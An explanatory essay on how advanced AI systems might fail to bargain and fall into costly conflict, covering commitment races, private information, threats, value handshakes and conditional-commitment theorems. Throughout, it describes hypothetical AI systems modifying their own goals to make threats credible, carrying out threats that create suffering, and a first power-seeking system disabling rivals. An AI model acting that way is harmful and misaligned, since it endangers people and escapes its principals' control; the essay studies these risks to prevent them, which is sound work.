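# Preventing bargaining failure between advanced AI systems: the risk, the proposals and the disagreements

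## What bargaining failure between AI systems is

Bargaining failure occurs when a negotiation ends in an outcome, such as a war or a carried-out threat, that every party likes less than some agreement they could have reached. Political scientists study it in wars, and economists study it in lawsuits that go to trial when a settlement would have saved both sides legal fees. AI safety researchers now apply the idea to advanced AI systems, which may come to negotiate with one another on behalf of different people, companies or states, or in pursuit of their own goals.

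Bargaining here means any effort to settle who gets what. DiGiovanni uses the word this way in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, following the economist Thomas Schelling. It includes trades between algorithms, lawsuits, and talks between countries that are each building advanced AI. AI systems might bargain over computing power, the terms of a legal settlement, or the design of a successor system that they train together. An AI system's principal is the person, company or state it acts for.

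Bargaining failure matters most in a multipolar scenario, a future with several AI systems, or AI-assisted groups, of comparable power. A single dominant system would have no comparably powerful rival to fight. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems. Clifton grants that one dominant actor seems safer in this respect at first sight, but he doubts that the full answer is so simple, given the large international relations literature on which distributions of power are safest.

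Carried-out threats count as bargaining failures because they leave the threatener worse off too, since it uses resources to inflict the harm and may face retaliation. If the target gives in, there is no bargaining failure in this sense, even if the result is unjust.

### A dispute over 100 units

Two AI systems, A and B, compete for a resource worth 100. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning the whole resource, and each loses 30 whether it wins or not. The expected value of fighting is therefore 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 for each system. Both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 20. These splits, which lie between 20/80 and 80/20, are called the bargaining range.

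The numbers are adapted from an example in *Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), where two parties divide $100 and war costs each of them $20. His general result is that if A wins with probability p, and conflict costs the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both sides do better than fighting when A's share is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is the sum of the costs, so a more destructive conflict leaves more deals that both sides prefer to it. Uneven odds move the range without changing its width. If A would win 70 percent of the time and conflict costs each side 30, the range for A runs from 40 to 100.

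Now suppose that each system has locked in a demand for 60. The demands add up to 120, more than the 100 units available, so the two fight. Each ends up with 20 on average, which means the fight destroys 60 units. Both would have preferred that the loser hand over all 100 units without a fight, since even the winner nets only 70.

Fearon asks why two sides go to war when there are deals that both prefer to fighting. Many historians call a war rational when the leaders who began it saw a gamble worth taking, but Fearon argues that this does not explain the war without a reason why the two sides did not take one of those deals. His proof that such deals exist assumes that there is a true probability of each side winning, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the parties can divide what they are fighting over.

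### Why rational parties might fight anyway

Clifton builds on Fearon in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human capabilities), which names three causes of costly conflict: private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination. He argues that this list is complete for parties who maximise expected value, except for a few implausible edge cases.

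Private information is what a party knows about its own strength or tolerance for losses that its counterpart does not. Suppose A is unsure how much B would lose by fighting, and thinks there is a three-quarters chance that the loss would be 30 and a one-quarter chance that it would be 5. If it is 30, B will settle for 20. If it is 5, B expects 45 from fighting and will accept no less. A can demand 55, which B accepts in either case, or 80, which B accepts only if its loss would be 30. If B refuses, they fight and A gets 20 on average. Demanding 80 therefore gives A an expected 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65, which is more than 55, so A demands 80 and runs a one-in-four risk of a conflict that both would rather avoid.

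B cannot solve the problem by telling A its costs, because a B with high costs would gain by claiming low ones, so A has no reason to believe the announcement. Fearon considers this incentive to misrepresent essential to the explanation, since the two sides could fix simple ignorance by talking. He illustrates it with the crisis of July 1914 and the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. In the second case, the two sides disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had much better intelligence, but they could not use it to persuade the Russians. The Russians would not have believed claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it. In the 100-unit dispute, such mutual overconfidence can eliminate the visible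 range. If each system is sure of winning, each values conflict at 70, and no division of 100 gives 70 to both.

The second cause of bargaining failure is that parties cannot make credible commitments, so they can end up fighting even when they agree completely about the facts. A party makes a credible commitment when it binds its own future conduct in a way that others can verify or have good reason to believe. Ordinary commerce depends on such commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) gives the examples of credit cards and consumer protection rules, which let buyers and sellers deal with people they have no reason to trust.

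Suppose that A and B will divide the 100 units next year, and that by then A's chance of winning a conflict will have risen from 50 to 90 percent. Next year B could expect only 10 − 30 = −20 from fighting, so A could demand everything and B would give in. Fighting today is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to B. A would promise B 40 next year, and both would prefer that to fighting now, but nothing will hold A to the promise once it is strong. So B attacks today. Fearon explains preventive war this way, and he adds that the declining side may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it wants to avoid the peace it would have to accept. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects the problem to be severe between humans and AI systems, because AI capabilities can jump quickly and unpredictably. Two AI systems that improve at different speeds would face it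 too.

Fearon also considers stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but he finds this explanation weaker because parties can usually add side payments or take turns. They could also draw lots, as in Clifton's example of two countries that agree to allocate a holy site at random. But the loser of the draw has no reason to concede unless something binds it to the result. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, so they are not listed here as a separate main cause.

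Bargaining can fail through miscoordination even when neither side has private information and both can commit perfectly. The bargaining range contains many agreements, and nothing in the range itself determines which one to choose. For example, A might like an 80/20 split best, while B likes 20/80 best. Stefan Torges, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describes the resulting failure as two agents each choosing a reasonable agreement, but not the same one. This can happen when the agents have different ideas of fairness or when each rushes to commit first.

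In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes the case in which both sides demand 60 percent. Each of two AI systems can lock a successor into that demand, and the other needs time to verify that it has done so. During the delay, both may lock in the demand. They would then have made incompatible commitments, which are demands that the parties have bound themselves to and that cannot all be met.

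This can happen even when neither system is foolish. Suppose a flexible system takes 40 when it meets a locked-in demand for 60, two flexible systems get 50 each, and two locked-in systems fight and get 20 each. A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B has locked in. Committing then brings A 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 on average, while staying flexible brings 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 48. So A commits, B makes the same estimate and commits too, and they fight. With these numbers, committing is the better choice whenever the chance that the other side has committed is below one third.

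DiGiovanni explains why a demand that lapses if it clashes with the other side's may not fix this. A counterpart who knows that A will back down in a clash has a reason to demand more, so A may prefer a demand that does not lapse.

Fearon gave coordination little weight. He thought it farfetched that two states would fight if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. But he was discussing the stag hunt, a game in which both sides rank the same outcome first. In the dispute over 100 units, the two sides rank different agreements first, and talking does not remove the advantage of committing before the other side does. Clifton's list therefore adds to Fearon's on this point. The addition matters a good deal for AI systems, because better disclosure and stronger promises do not by themselves prevent miscoordination.

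All three causes get worse when the parties have what Clifton calls conflict-prone preferences, such as spite or a taste for risk, which shrink the bargaining range. If A and B each count every unit the other receives as half a unit lost to themselves, a share of 40 is worth 40 − 30 = 10 to A, because B gets the other 60. Fighting is also worth 20 − 10 = 10, so A refuses anything below 40. B does the same, and the range shrinks from 20–80 to 40–60. A wrong guess about the other side's limit is then much more likely to land outside the range. If they count each unit the other receives as a full unit lost, only the even split remains, and it is no better than fighting. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely and worries more about milder versions, which some kinds of training might produce.

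Other writers give similar lists of causes. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes inability to commit, hawkish commitments that clash, different notions of fairness, malevolent preferences, and uncertainty or false beliefs about the other party. As the inclusion of false beliefs suggests, Clifton's claim that his list is complete applies only to ideal reasoners. In his 2020 agenda, he concedes that real AI systems may use a mix of heuristics that no utility function captures well. Such systems could also fight by mistake.

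### What may differ for AI systems

States and people have always faced these problems, but AI might change how well the parties can bind themselves and how much they can learn about each other. Clifton's agenda lists shifts in three abilities: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or creating successors, and modeling other agents.

Much of this follows from AI systems being software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can easily duplicate such systems, and so spread the cost of training one over millions of instances. Copying could also help in bargaining. A could give B a copy of itself, which no head of state can do, and let B examine it until B is satisfied that it understands A's commitments. Two systems could also build a successor whose goal is to act according to their treaty, which Clifton calls a value handshake.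 DiGiovanni adds interpretability tools, which might let outsiders check a commitment by examining a model's internal workings, and further training that changes a model's goals.

Such abilities would allow conditional commitments, which depend on what the other parties have committed to. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A system that can read its counterpart's binding instructions could adopt the rule "cooperate if and only if the other has committed to this same rule". If both adopt it, both cooperate, and neither gains by defecting.

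The same power can make threats more believable. Clifton observes that the law typically does not let someone who makes a threat ask to be locked up for failing to carry it out. Such limits on how people can bind themselves may be a good thing, and AI systems might not face them. Two AI systems with excellent commitment devices can also still lock in 60 and 60. Whether the new abilities help on balance depends on which arrive first and how the systems use them.

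### Accidents, misalignment and wanted wars

Bargaining failure differs from several other dangers that involve AI systems and conflict, such as accidents. If a defence system opens fire because of a faulty sensor, repairing the sensor beforehand would have prevented the fighting, whereas bargaining can fail even when every component works as its designers intended. Hammond and colleagues make a related distinction between failures to cooperate among agents with the same goal and failures among agents with different goals. They call the first kind miscoordination, which is confusing because Clifton uses that word for cases where the parties want different things.

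Misalignment is also distinct from bargaining failure. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. Two intent-aligned systems can still fight because their principals want different things. For example, A and B might serve different companies and each lock in a demand for 60 of the 100 units. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning AI agents with different actors does not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge. Two misaligned systems, meanwhile, might divide the 100 units peacefully and leave people with nothing, which would be a disaster even though the bargaining succeeded. In Goldstein's scenario of war between humanity and AI, misalignment gives the two sides conflicting goals, and failed bargaining leads them to war.

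Finally, a principal may want a war and order its system to fight one. Better bargaining methods do little to prevent this, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* sets such cases aside as problems of human motivation. It focuses on "unendorsed conflict", which results from decisions that none of the principals would endorse after an appropriate process of reflection. It acknowledges that this definition is vague, and some cases are hard to classify in practice. A principal might tell its system to be tough, approve the demand for 60 without asking what the other side was about to lock in, and be appalled by the result. If the other principal would also disown its part, the conflict was unendorsed, even though a human approved the demand.

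## The case that bargaining failure is a separate catastrophic risk

Most AI safety research aims at alignment, but intent-aligned systems might still fight each other. The size of this remaining risk depends on how likely and how destructive such fights would be. Clifton argued in his 2020 agenda that the losses from failed bargaining may grow massively with the parties' capabilities. AI systems that control weapons or large parts of an economy could lose far more than the parties to a lawsuit. Torges, who set out the rest of the argument in a 2021 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, counts human extinction among the possible results.

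### Aligned parties at the brink of war

Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to show that alignment is not enough. The American and Soviet governments both regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense both were aligned with human values, yet they came close to fighting one. Torges thinks both sides would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war. He adds that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been certain of avoiding it.

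The crisis ended peacefully, though, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to remove missiles from Turkey. It shows that two governments can enter a dangerous standoff even when both dread war, but also that they can find a deal under great pressure, and one case is weak evidence about how often standoffs end in war. The argument therefore depends mostly on the remark about superintelligent leaders. Torges needs to explain why better negotiators would not find the deal, and he offers two reasons.

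### Why skill may not single out one agreement

In the dispute over 100 units, negotiating skill can help the parties reach the bargaining range, but it does not determine which point in the range they should agree on.

An even split seems obvious in that dispute only because the two sides are exactly alike. Suppose instead that A can use all 100 units, B can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Economists have two well-known rules for such cases. The Nash bargaining solution picks the split with the largest product of the two gains, which gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. That fraction is two thirds here, so A gets about 67 and B about 33. If A follows the second rule and B follows the first, A demands 67 and B demands 50, which is more than the 100 units available. Both rules rest on axioms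 that sound reasonable, and neither system has made an error that more intelligence would correct.

Torges argues that a party may reject a poor share, even if that leaves it with nothing, because it has committed itself to refusing offers it considers unfair. Such a commitment makes it harder to exploit than a party that accepts anything. An AI system could acquire this commitment through training that resembles evolution, by imitating people who have it, or because its developers deliberately built it in.

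People differ in this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Torges cites work by Henrich and colleagues (2005), in which average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent among Western university students but ranged from 25 to 57 percent across fifteen small-scale societies. He takes this as a hint that upbringing teaches people different standards, as separate training might do with AI systems. He also cites a review which found that in most studies, people cooperated less with people from other cultures than with their own. He calls this weak evidence, since ordinary distrust of strangers would also explain it. In a March 2021 overview of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research, Clifton reports similar failures between simple learning agents from separate training runs.

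### Different beliefs about each other

Torges's other reason is that parties may start from different beliefs. Game theorists usually assume that everyone begins with the same estimates of what the others might be hiding. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) points out that nothing ensures this for AI systems built by different developers, and shows how a mismatch can lead one system to carry out a threat.

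Suppose B threatens to do 50 units of harm to A unless A hands over 20. A does not know whether B has bound itself to carry out the threat. Giving in makes sense for A only if it thinks the chance that B is bound is above 40 percent, because 0.4 × 50 = 20. B believes that A puts this chance at 60 percent, so B expects A to give in and binds itself. But A puts the chance at only 20 percent, expects to lose 10 by refusing, and refuses. B carries out the threat, so A loses 50 and B loses whatever it spends on the attack. If both had started from 60 percent, A would have given in, and if both had started from 20 percent, B would have foreseen the refusal and not bound itself. In Clifton's model, nobody carries out a threat when the two sides share a starting estimate.

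More evidence would not necessarily bring the estimates together. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* describes cases where several models of another agent fit the available data about equally well. Rivals also have reasons to hide what they are like. Torges adds that a trained neural network's starting estimates could depend on accidents, such as its random initial settings or the opponents it happened to meet in training.

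There is also no neutral estimate that both sides could adopt. In the example, B does better if both adopt 60 percent and A does better if both adopt 20 percent, so choosing a shared estimate is another dispute over who gets what.

### Bargaining over how to bargain

Trying to agree on a rule before discussing the shares doesn't remove the conflict, because every rule favours someone. In the case where B can use only 50 units, the choice between the two rules moves about 17 units from one side to the other, so A and B have as much reason to quarrel over the rule as over the units. Any fair way they look for to choose the rule will favour someone too. Torges concludes that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down", and he warns against counting on future AI systems to solve the problem just because they will be more capable.

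Torges considers the reply that sufficiently reasonable agents might look together for the correct principles of bargaining, or at least for principles that both can accept. He answers that nothing guarantees that AI development will select for this kind of reasoning. Development may also have already fixed a system's preferences about bargaining methods, by accident or by design.

The reply is stronger than this answer allows. People face the same regress and often get out of it. Companies that disagree about what a contract means will often accept an arbitrator. The stakes can also shrink from one level to the next. A and B could toss a coin to choose between the two rules, which would give A about 58 units on average. If they then disagreed about the coin's odds, only a few units would be at stake, and each would have good reason to give way rather than risk a fight. Agreement isn't guaranteed,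 but the regress doesn't show that it is unlikely.

Even a small disagreement can cause a large conflict. If each side has bound itself to refuse anything less than its demand, demands that add up to 101 percent of what is in dispute can cause the same war as demands that add up to 150 percent. Deliberation helps only parties that are still free to change their minds. In his later writing, Clifton suggests a ladder of conditional commitments, in which parties whose demands clash at one level must try to settle the clash through a bargaining process at the next. That could help a good deal, provided the parties adopt compatible ladders before they bind themselves to anything else. The argument for a serious risk therefore depends on whether AI systems, or the people in charge of them, will commit before they have talked.

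### Commitment races

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that they may be under pressure to do this. It uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. The same move works in the dispute over 100 units, where fighting is worth 20 to each side. If A binds itself to a demand for 79 and B finds out in time, B will accept the remaining 21 rather than fight for an expected 20. By committing first, A gets 29 units more than it would from an even split.

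Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten or give in whenever they expect to benefit. An agent moves "first" if it commits before learning about its rival's commitments, regardless of which agent acts earlier in time. Committing first lets it shape the rival's behaviour, while an agent that learns first will adapt. Each agent therefore gains by committing early, when it knows least, even though all of them would be better off if everyone studied the situation before committing.

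This is also his answer to the objection that a very intelligent system would never make such a foolish commitment. The system might make the commitment early, before it is that intelligent, and be stuck with it later.

A race of this kind would be unfair but fairly harmless if each side could see the other's commitments immediately, because the slower side would give in. Delay makes it dangerous, as in the case of the two locked-in demands for 60. While B is still inspecting A's code, it can't tell whether A has committed, so B may commit as well.

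Faster inspection would shorten the delay and help a party notice a dangerous commitment in time to give in. But Clifton points out that it also gives parties more reason to make such commitments, just as a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen.

DiGiovanni warns that promising to back down in every clash invites higher demands, and backing down only some of the time can invite them too. Suppose A demands 60 and sometimes gives way when B insists on 79. B can accept 40, or it can insist and get 79 when A gives way and 20 when they fight. B does better by insisting if A gives way more than about 34 percent of the time. A must therefore hold firm in about two thirds of clashes to discourage B, and each of those clashes is a fight if B has already locked in its demand. At the extreme, Torges describes a system that accepts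 every proposal. It would never fight, but he doubts that any developer would accept a system so easy to exploit, and bargaining can fail once a system refuses some proposals.

Devastating threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AI systems. He says that people cannot make a lifelong vow at will, whereas an AI system's code can be altered to contain one. He also argues that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and that reputation may restrain them less if a single threat can be devastating enough. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) similarly argue that an advanced system might change its own goals to promise, threaten or resist blackmail more effectively. This would work only if others could at least partly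 observe those goals.

Kokotajlo's most concrete scenario involves two systems that want only to protect themselves. Each modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war. With the figures from the earlier example, 67 and 50, each would see the other as the bully.

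Kokotajlo labelled his claims "weakly held" and wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one, though a year later he added that it was among the most important things to think about. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) dismisses the problem, but its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument in April 2025, within days of posting it. He or she still thinks the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

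### How large the risk is

The size of the risk is the chance of a multipolar scenario, times the chance of catastrophic conflict within one, times the loss if that conflict happens. Torges and Kokotajlo give no numbers for the total or for any of the three factors. In his overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton assumes that catastrophic conflict is likely enough to deserve concern and notes that "some very smart people disagree".

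The first part has received the most formal treatment. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, model a race in which the first power-seeking AI system tries to disable all later ones. It succeeds if it can prepare its attack before the second system arrives and builds a defence. If the second system arrives 15 days later on average, and an attack takes about 30 days to prepare and a defence about 3, the chance that a single system ends up dominant is about 0.3 percent. Someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take days might put it at 92 percent or more. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, although the two philosophers tentatively argue for inputs that favour a single winner.

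Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that multipolar outcomes, with many advanced AI systems, are safer than outcomes with a single dominant one. In their thought experiment, each new system has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. A single dominant system would therefore give humanity one chance in ten, while about a tenth of a large population of systems would take humanity's side. They acknowledge that lasting conflict between the systems could reverse this conclusion, but they do not estimate how likely such conflict is.

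The second and least certain part of the calculation is the likelihood that bargaining fails, which may be higher with more than two parties. Fearon's proof that there is always a deal both sides prefer to war covers two parties. Gallop, in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that war can be an equilibrium in a three-player bargaining game even without private information or commitment problems. A simple example, separate from Gallop's model, shows how a third party can make a deal unstable. Suppose any two of three systems can seize all 100 units from the third at a joint cost of 10. However the units are divided, some pair holds no more than 67 and could have 90 by attacking. If A and B attack C and take 45 each, all three would have preferred a split of 48, 48 and 4. But under that split B and C together hold only 52, so they have a reason to attack A.

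*AI and the Probability of Conflict* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, from his book *The Precipice*, of a 10 percent chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the coming century. The estimate is several years old and covers a different danger, but it gives a sense of scale. Suppose the chance of a multipolar scenario is 50 percent. If 2 percent of such scenarios end in catastrophic conflict, the total risk is 1 percent, a tenth of Ord's figure. If 20 percent do, the total risk matches his figure. Raising the chance of a multipolar scenario to 100 percent would only double the result, but reasonable people could differ by a factor of ten or more about the share of such scenarios that end in catastrophe. Most of the disagreement about the size of the risk is therefore about how often powerful AI systems would fail to settle.

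The loss could also vary widely in severity. In milder cases, AI systems might waste resources in a long conflict or miss out on trades, leaving civilisation well short of what it could have been. A war could also cause human extinction. Torges, like Clifton, thinks the worst cases could be worse than extinction.

### Why s-risks change the ranking

Those worst cases explain much of the interest in the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives priority to s-risks, and in 2021 it believed that some of the largest come from agents that cause suffering on purpose. A misaligned AI system that is indifferent to people might kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to make anyone suffer. A system that makes threats would have a reason, because a threat works best when it involves whatever the target most wants to prevent. If the target cares about the welfare of people or other sentient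 beings, an effective threat is to create suffering, perhaps on an enormous scale. The s-risk comes from threats that fail and are then carried out, though most might succeed or never be made.

On this view, aligning an AI system without making it competent at bargaining could make the worst outcomes more likely, because rivals could put pressure on a system that shares human values by threatening what humans care about. Kokotajlo writes that if an aligned system got into such fights, "We'd wish we built a paperclip maximizer instead", referring to the stock example of an AI system with a pointless goal.

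How much this changes the ranking depends on how bad one thinks these outcomes are. To use invented numbers, suppose a misalignment catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and catastrophic conflict has a 1 percent chance. If both would be about as bad as extinction, misalignment is ten times as important. Now suppose one in ten of those conflicts includes carried-out threats on an astronomical scale. Someone who considers that outcome 200 times as bad as extinction would give it twice the weight of misalignment, even though its chance is only 0.1 percent. Someone who considers it five times as bad would still put misalignment far ahead. Small changes to these numbers can reverse the order.

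People's priorities matter more when the conflict is between misaligned systems. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and flourish would see little further harm in such a war, because the future is already lost once misaligned systems are in control. But the war could still greatly increase suffering, so someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering has reason to work on preventing it even if alignment fails. Clifton accepts that the case for this work is clearer for people who prioritise reducing suffering, but he thinks it holds for others too, since conflict could cause extinction directly, make other disasters more likely, or waste much of what civilisation might have achieved.

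People who put misalignment first can also argue that it is a risk in every scenario, including one with a single dominant system, whereas bargaining failure requires at least two powerful parties. Clifton notes that a system's wish to harm others could itself be an alignment failure, so alignment research may remove one cause of conflict. If alignment succeeds, people will also have capable assistants, and Clifton agrees that these would help people make AI systems cooperative. Clifton also agrees that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate because it is useful to them.

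## The case that capable, aligned AI systems would avoid costly conflict anyway

AI systems that lose resources by fighting have a reason to learn how to avoid it, and very capable systems may become very good at this. The Center on Long-Term Risk credits the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" to Allan Dafoe, who used it in a private exchange for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be "extremely capable at cooperating" with one another. Dafoe, whom the careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduces as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, does not necessarily believe the hypothesis he named. He also helped to found the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports research on such cooperation.

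People who doubt that AI systems will cooperate this well can still expect aligned ones to avoid disaster, because a system that tries to do what its principal wants should consult the principal before starting a war.

Some people who work on preventing conflict share this optimism in part. In an August 2023 post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he finds particular arguments for this conclusion overconfident, and he thinks that together they lead people to undervalue technical work on the problem.

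### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested one way AI systems might cooperate better than people. Dai pointed out that two companies that want to work together can either trade or merge. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts, and put up with missed deals when one side knows something the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that two AI systems might find merging much more attractive than companies do, because they could create a third AI that serves them both.

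A value handshake is a merger of this kind, with a treaty as the successor's goal. It could avert the preventive attack described earlier, in which B strikes today because nothing will hold A to its promise of 40 units once A is stronger. Both systems would hand their resources to the successor now, with instructions to give B its 40 units next year. A would then never become strong enough to break the promise. This works only if B can check the successor's goal and each side is sure that the other hasn't kept a hidden reserve.

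Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) comes closest to defending the hypothesis. He thinks AI systems will probably coordinate far more easily than people can, for example by combining their utility functions, the scores each uses to rank outcomes. He also expects this ability to be important to a system's competitiveness, which would give developers a reason to build it in. Peace between AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people, though. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that the same laws would protect human property. Dai answers that systems able to merge wouldn't need such laws.

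Merging also leaves the parties to decide who gets what. Suppose each of the 100 units adds one point to the score of whichever party receives it, and the merged successor maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. If A's score has a weight of 60 percent and B's has 40 percent, the successor gives all 100 units to A, because each unit adds more to the sum that way. A treaty that fixes the shares avoids this, but A and B must first agree on the shares, so the handshake is a way to enforce a bargain they have already struck.

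*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a sceptical forum post from 2023, doubts that AI systems will have explicit utility functions to combine. It also compares two AI systems reading each other's code to two people studying each other's brain scans, and concludes that the idea would need much better interpretability. The objection about utility functions is weaker against a treaty, because the parties could train a successor to follow a written agreement without extracting a utility function from either parent. They would still have to verify what they had trained, so the objection about interpretability still applies.

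### What conditional commitments make possible

Two systems can also stay separate and each bind itself on the condition that the other does the same. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) covers any game in which two players each choose from a finite list of moves. It proves that, with a suitable set of commitment devices, the players can reach in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. These outcomes include efficient ones, in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse.

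One of their examples, with the payoffs multiplied by ten, fits the dispute over 100 units if nobody can split the prize. Each side either fights or gives way. If both fight, each gets 20 on average. If only one gives way, the other takes all 100, and if both give way, neither gets anything. Without commitments, each side does better by fighting whatever the other does, so both fight.

Now suppose each side submits a lottery over who gives way, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If both name the same lottery, the device adds the two numbers, drops any whole part and uses the remainder as the draw. If they name different lotteries, both play their fallback moves. Suppose A and B both name an even lottery, pick their numbers at random and choose fighting as the fallback. Each can then expect 50 units. Neither can rig the draw, because one random number is enough to make the remainder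 random. A side that names a different lottery triggers the fight and gets only 20 units. The loser of the draw can't back out, because the device moves for it.

The theorem assumes that both players know the whole game, including each other's payoffs, and that each commitment device can respond to the other's device. Commitment is voluntary, because each player can still play the original game. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they leave open what happens when a device is only partly observable. AI systems that can inspect copies of each other might meet these assumptions more closely than states or companies do.

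Kalai and colleagues say that the same technique works with more than two players if those who punish a deviation can coordinate. But an equilibrium guarantees only that no player can gain by deviating alone. In the earlier example of three systems, any two could gain by joining forces against the third, and the theorem does not rule this out.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

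Private information makes the task harder. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the analysis to players who know things about themselves that others do not. Conditional commitments between such players can reach only outcomes in which nobody gains by pretending to have different information. In some settings, no such outcome is efficient.

Inspection can help here because it lets a party prove what it could otherwise only claim. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, retells an example of Clifton's in the Alignment Newsletter. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other always refuses less than $4. The second player might be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it might have permanently committed itself to refusing low offers. Both explanations fit every past round, but they predict different responses to an offer of $1 in a single final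 game. Observing more of these rounds won't show which explanation is right, but inspecting the player's code might.

Proof could also prevent a fight in the earlier case where A demanded 80 units without knowing whether B would lose 30 units or only 5 by fighting. If B would lose only 5 and can prove it, B has a reason to do so, because A can then offer it 46 units, one more than B expects from fighting. If B could prove this but stays silent, A can infer that B would lose 30 and safely demand 79, so B doesn't fight in either case. Economists call this unraveling, because silence itself becomes informative.

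The argument fails when the proof would expose a weakness. B might be unable to show how strong its forces are without also revealing how a secret weapon works. Clifton suggests that two systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the parties need for a bargain. B could also reveal its strength and its secret only if A had committed to settle the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as a war, and not to use the secret against B. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022) shows that an efficient equilibrium is always available to parties who can disclose and commit in this way.

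### Getting from an available agreement to an actual one

The parties may not reach a particular equilibrium even when it is available. In the game with the indivisible prize, every lottery from 20/80 to 80/20 is an equilibrium, and so is fighting. If each party names a lottery that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning, the lotteries don't match and the parties fight, just as they did after each locked in a demand for 60.

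Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require "a high degree of coordination". They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with an endless stack of contracts, where a contract takes effect only if both sign it. The two would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but Kalai and colleagues think the pair would be fairly likely to do so if they could talk first, as people do in real life.

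This is a good reason for optimism about systems that talk before they commit. A buyer and a seller usually have time to talk and gain little by signing early, but two AI systems in a commitment race might have less time and more to gain. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally proposed that each system avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment, and presented this as an easy way to resist the other side's influence. But each side would then choose its demand without knowing the other's, so the demands could still clash.

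Someone could instead design the set of commitments so that fewer bad outcomes are possible. *Commitment Design*, a preliminary paper by Xiong (2018), proves that a commitment protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome, and contrasts this with the many outcomes in the theorem of Kalai and colleagues. The result would help a great deal if rival AI systems accepted the same protocol, but they would have to accept it before committing to anything else, and each might prefer a protocol that favours its own side.

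### The early period

Even if mature AI systems could solve the problems of trust and private information, early ones might not get the chance. Clifton imagines systems that can't yet inspect each other but could design successors that are open to inspection. If the redesign is slow and difficult, a system that attempts it may fall behind its rival.

Suppose A would need several months to make itself inspectable, during which its chance of winning a fight would drop from 50 to 30 percent. The deals that both sides prefer to fighting would then give A 0 to 60 units instead of 20 to 80. If A expects to land in the middle of the range, becoming transparent lowers its share from 50 to 30. Staying opaque brings 50 if the two reach a deal and 20 if they fight, so A will stay opaque unless it puts the chance of a fight above two thirds. Both could avoid the loss by redesigning themselves at the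 same pace, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the plan.

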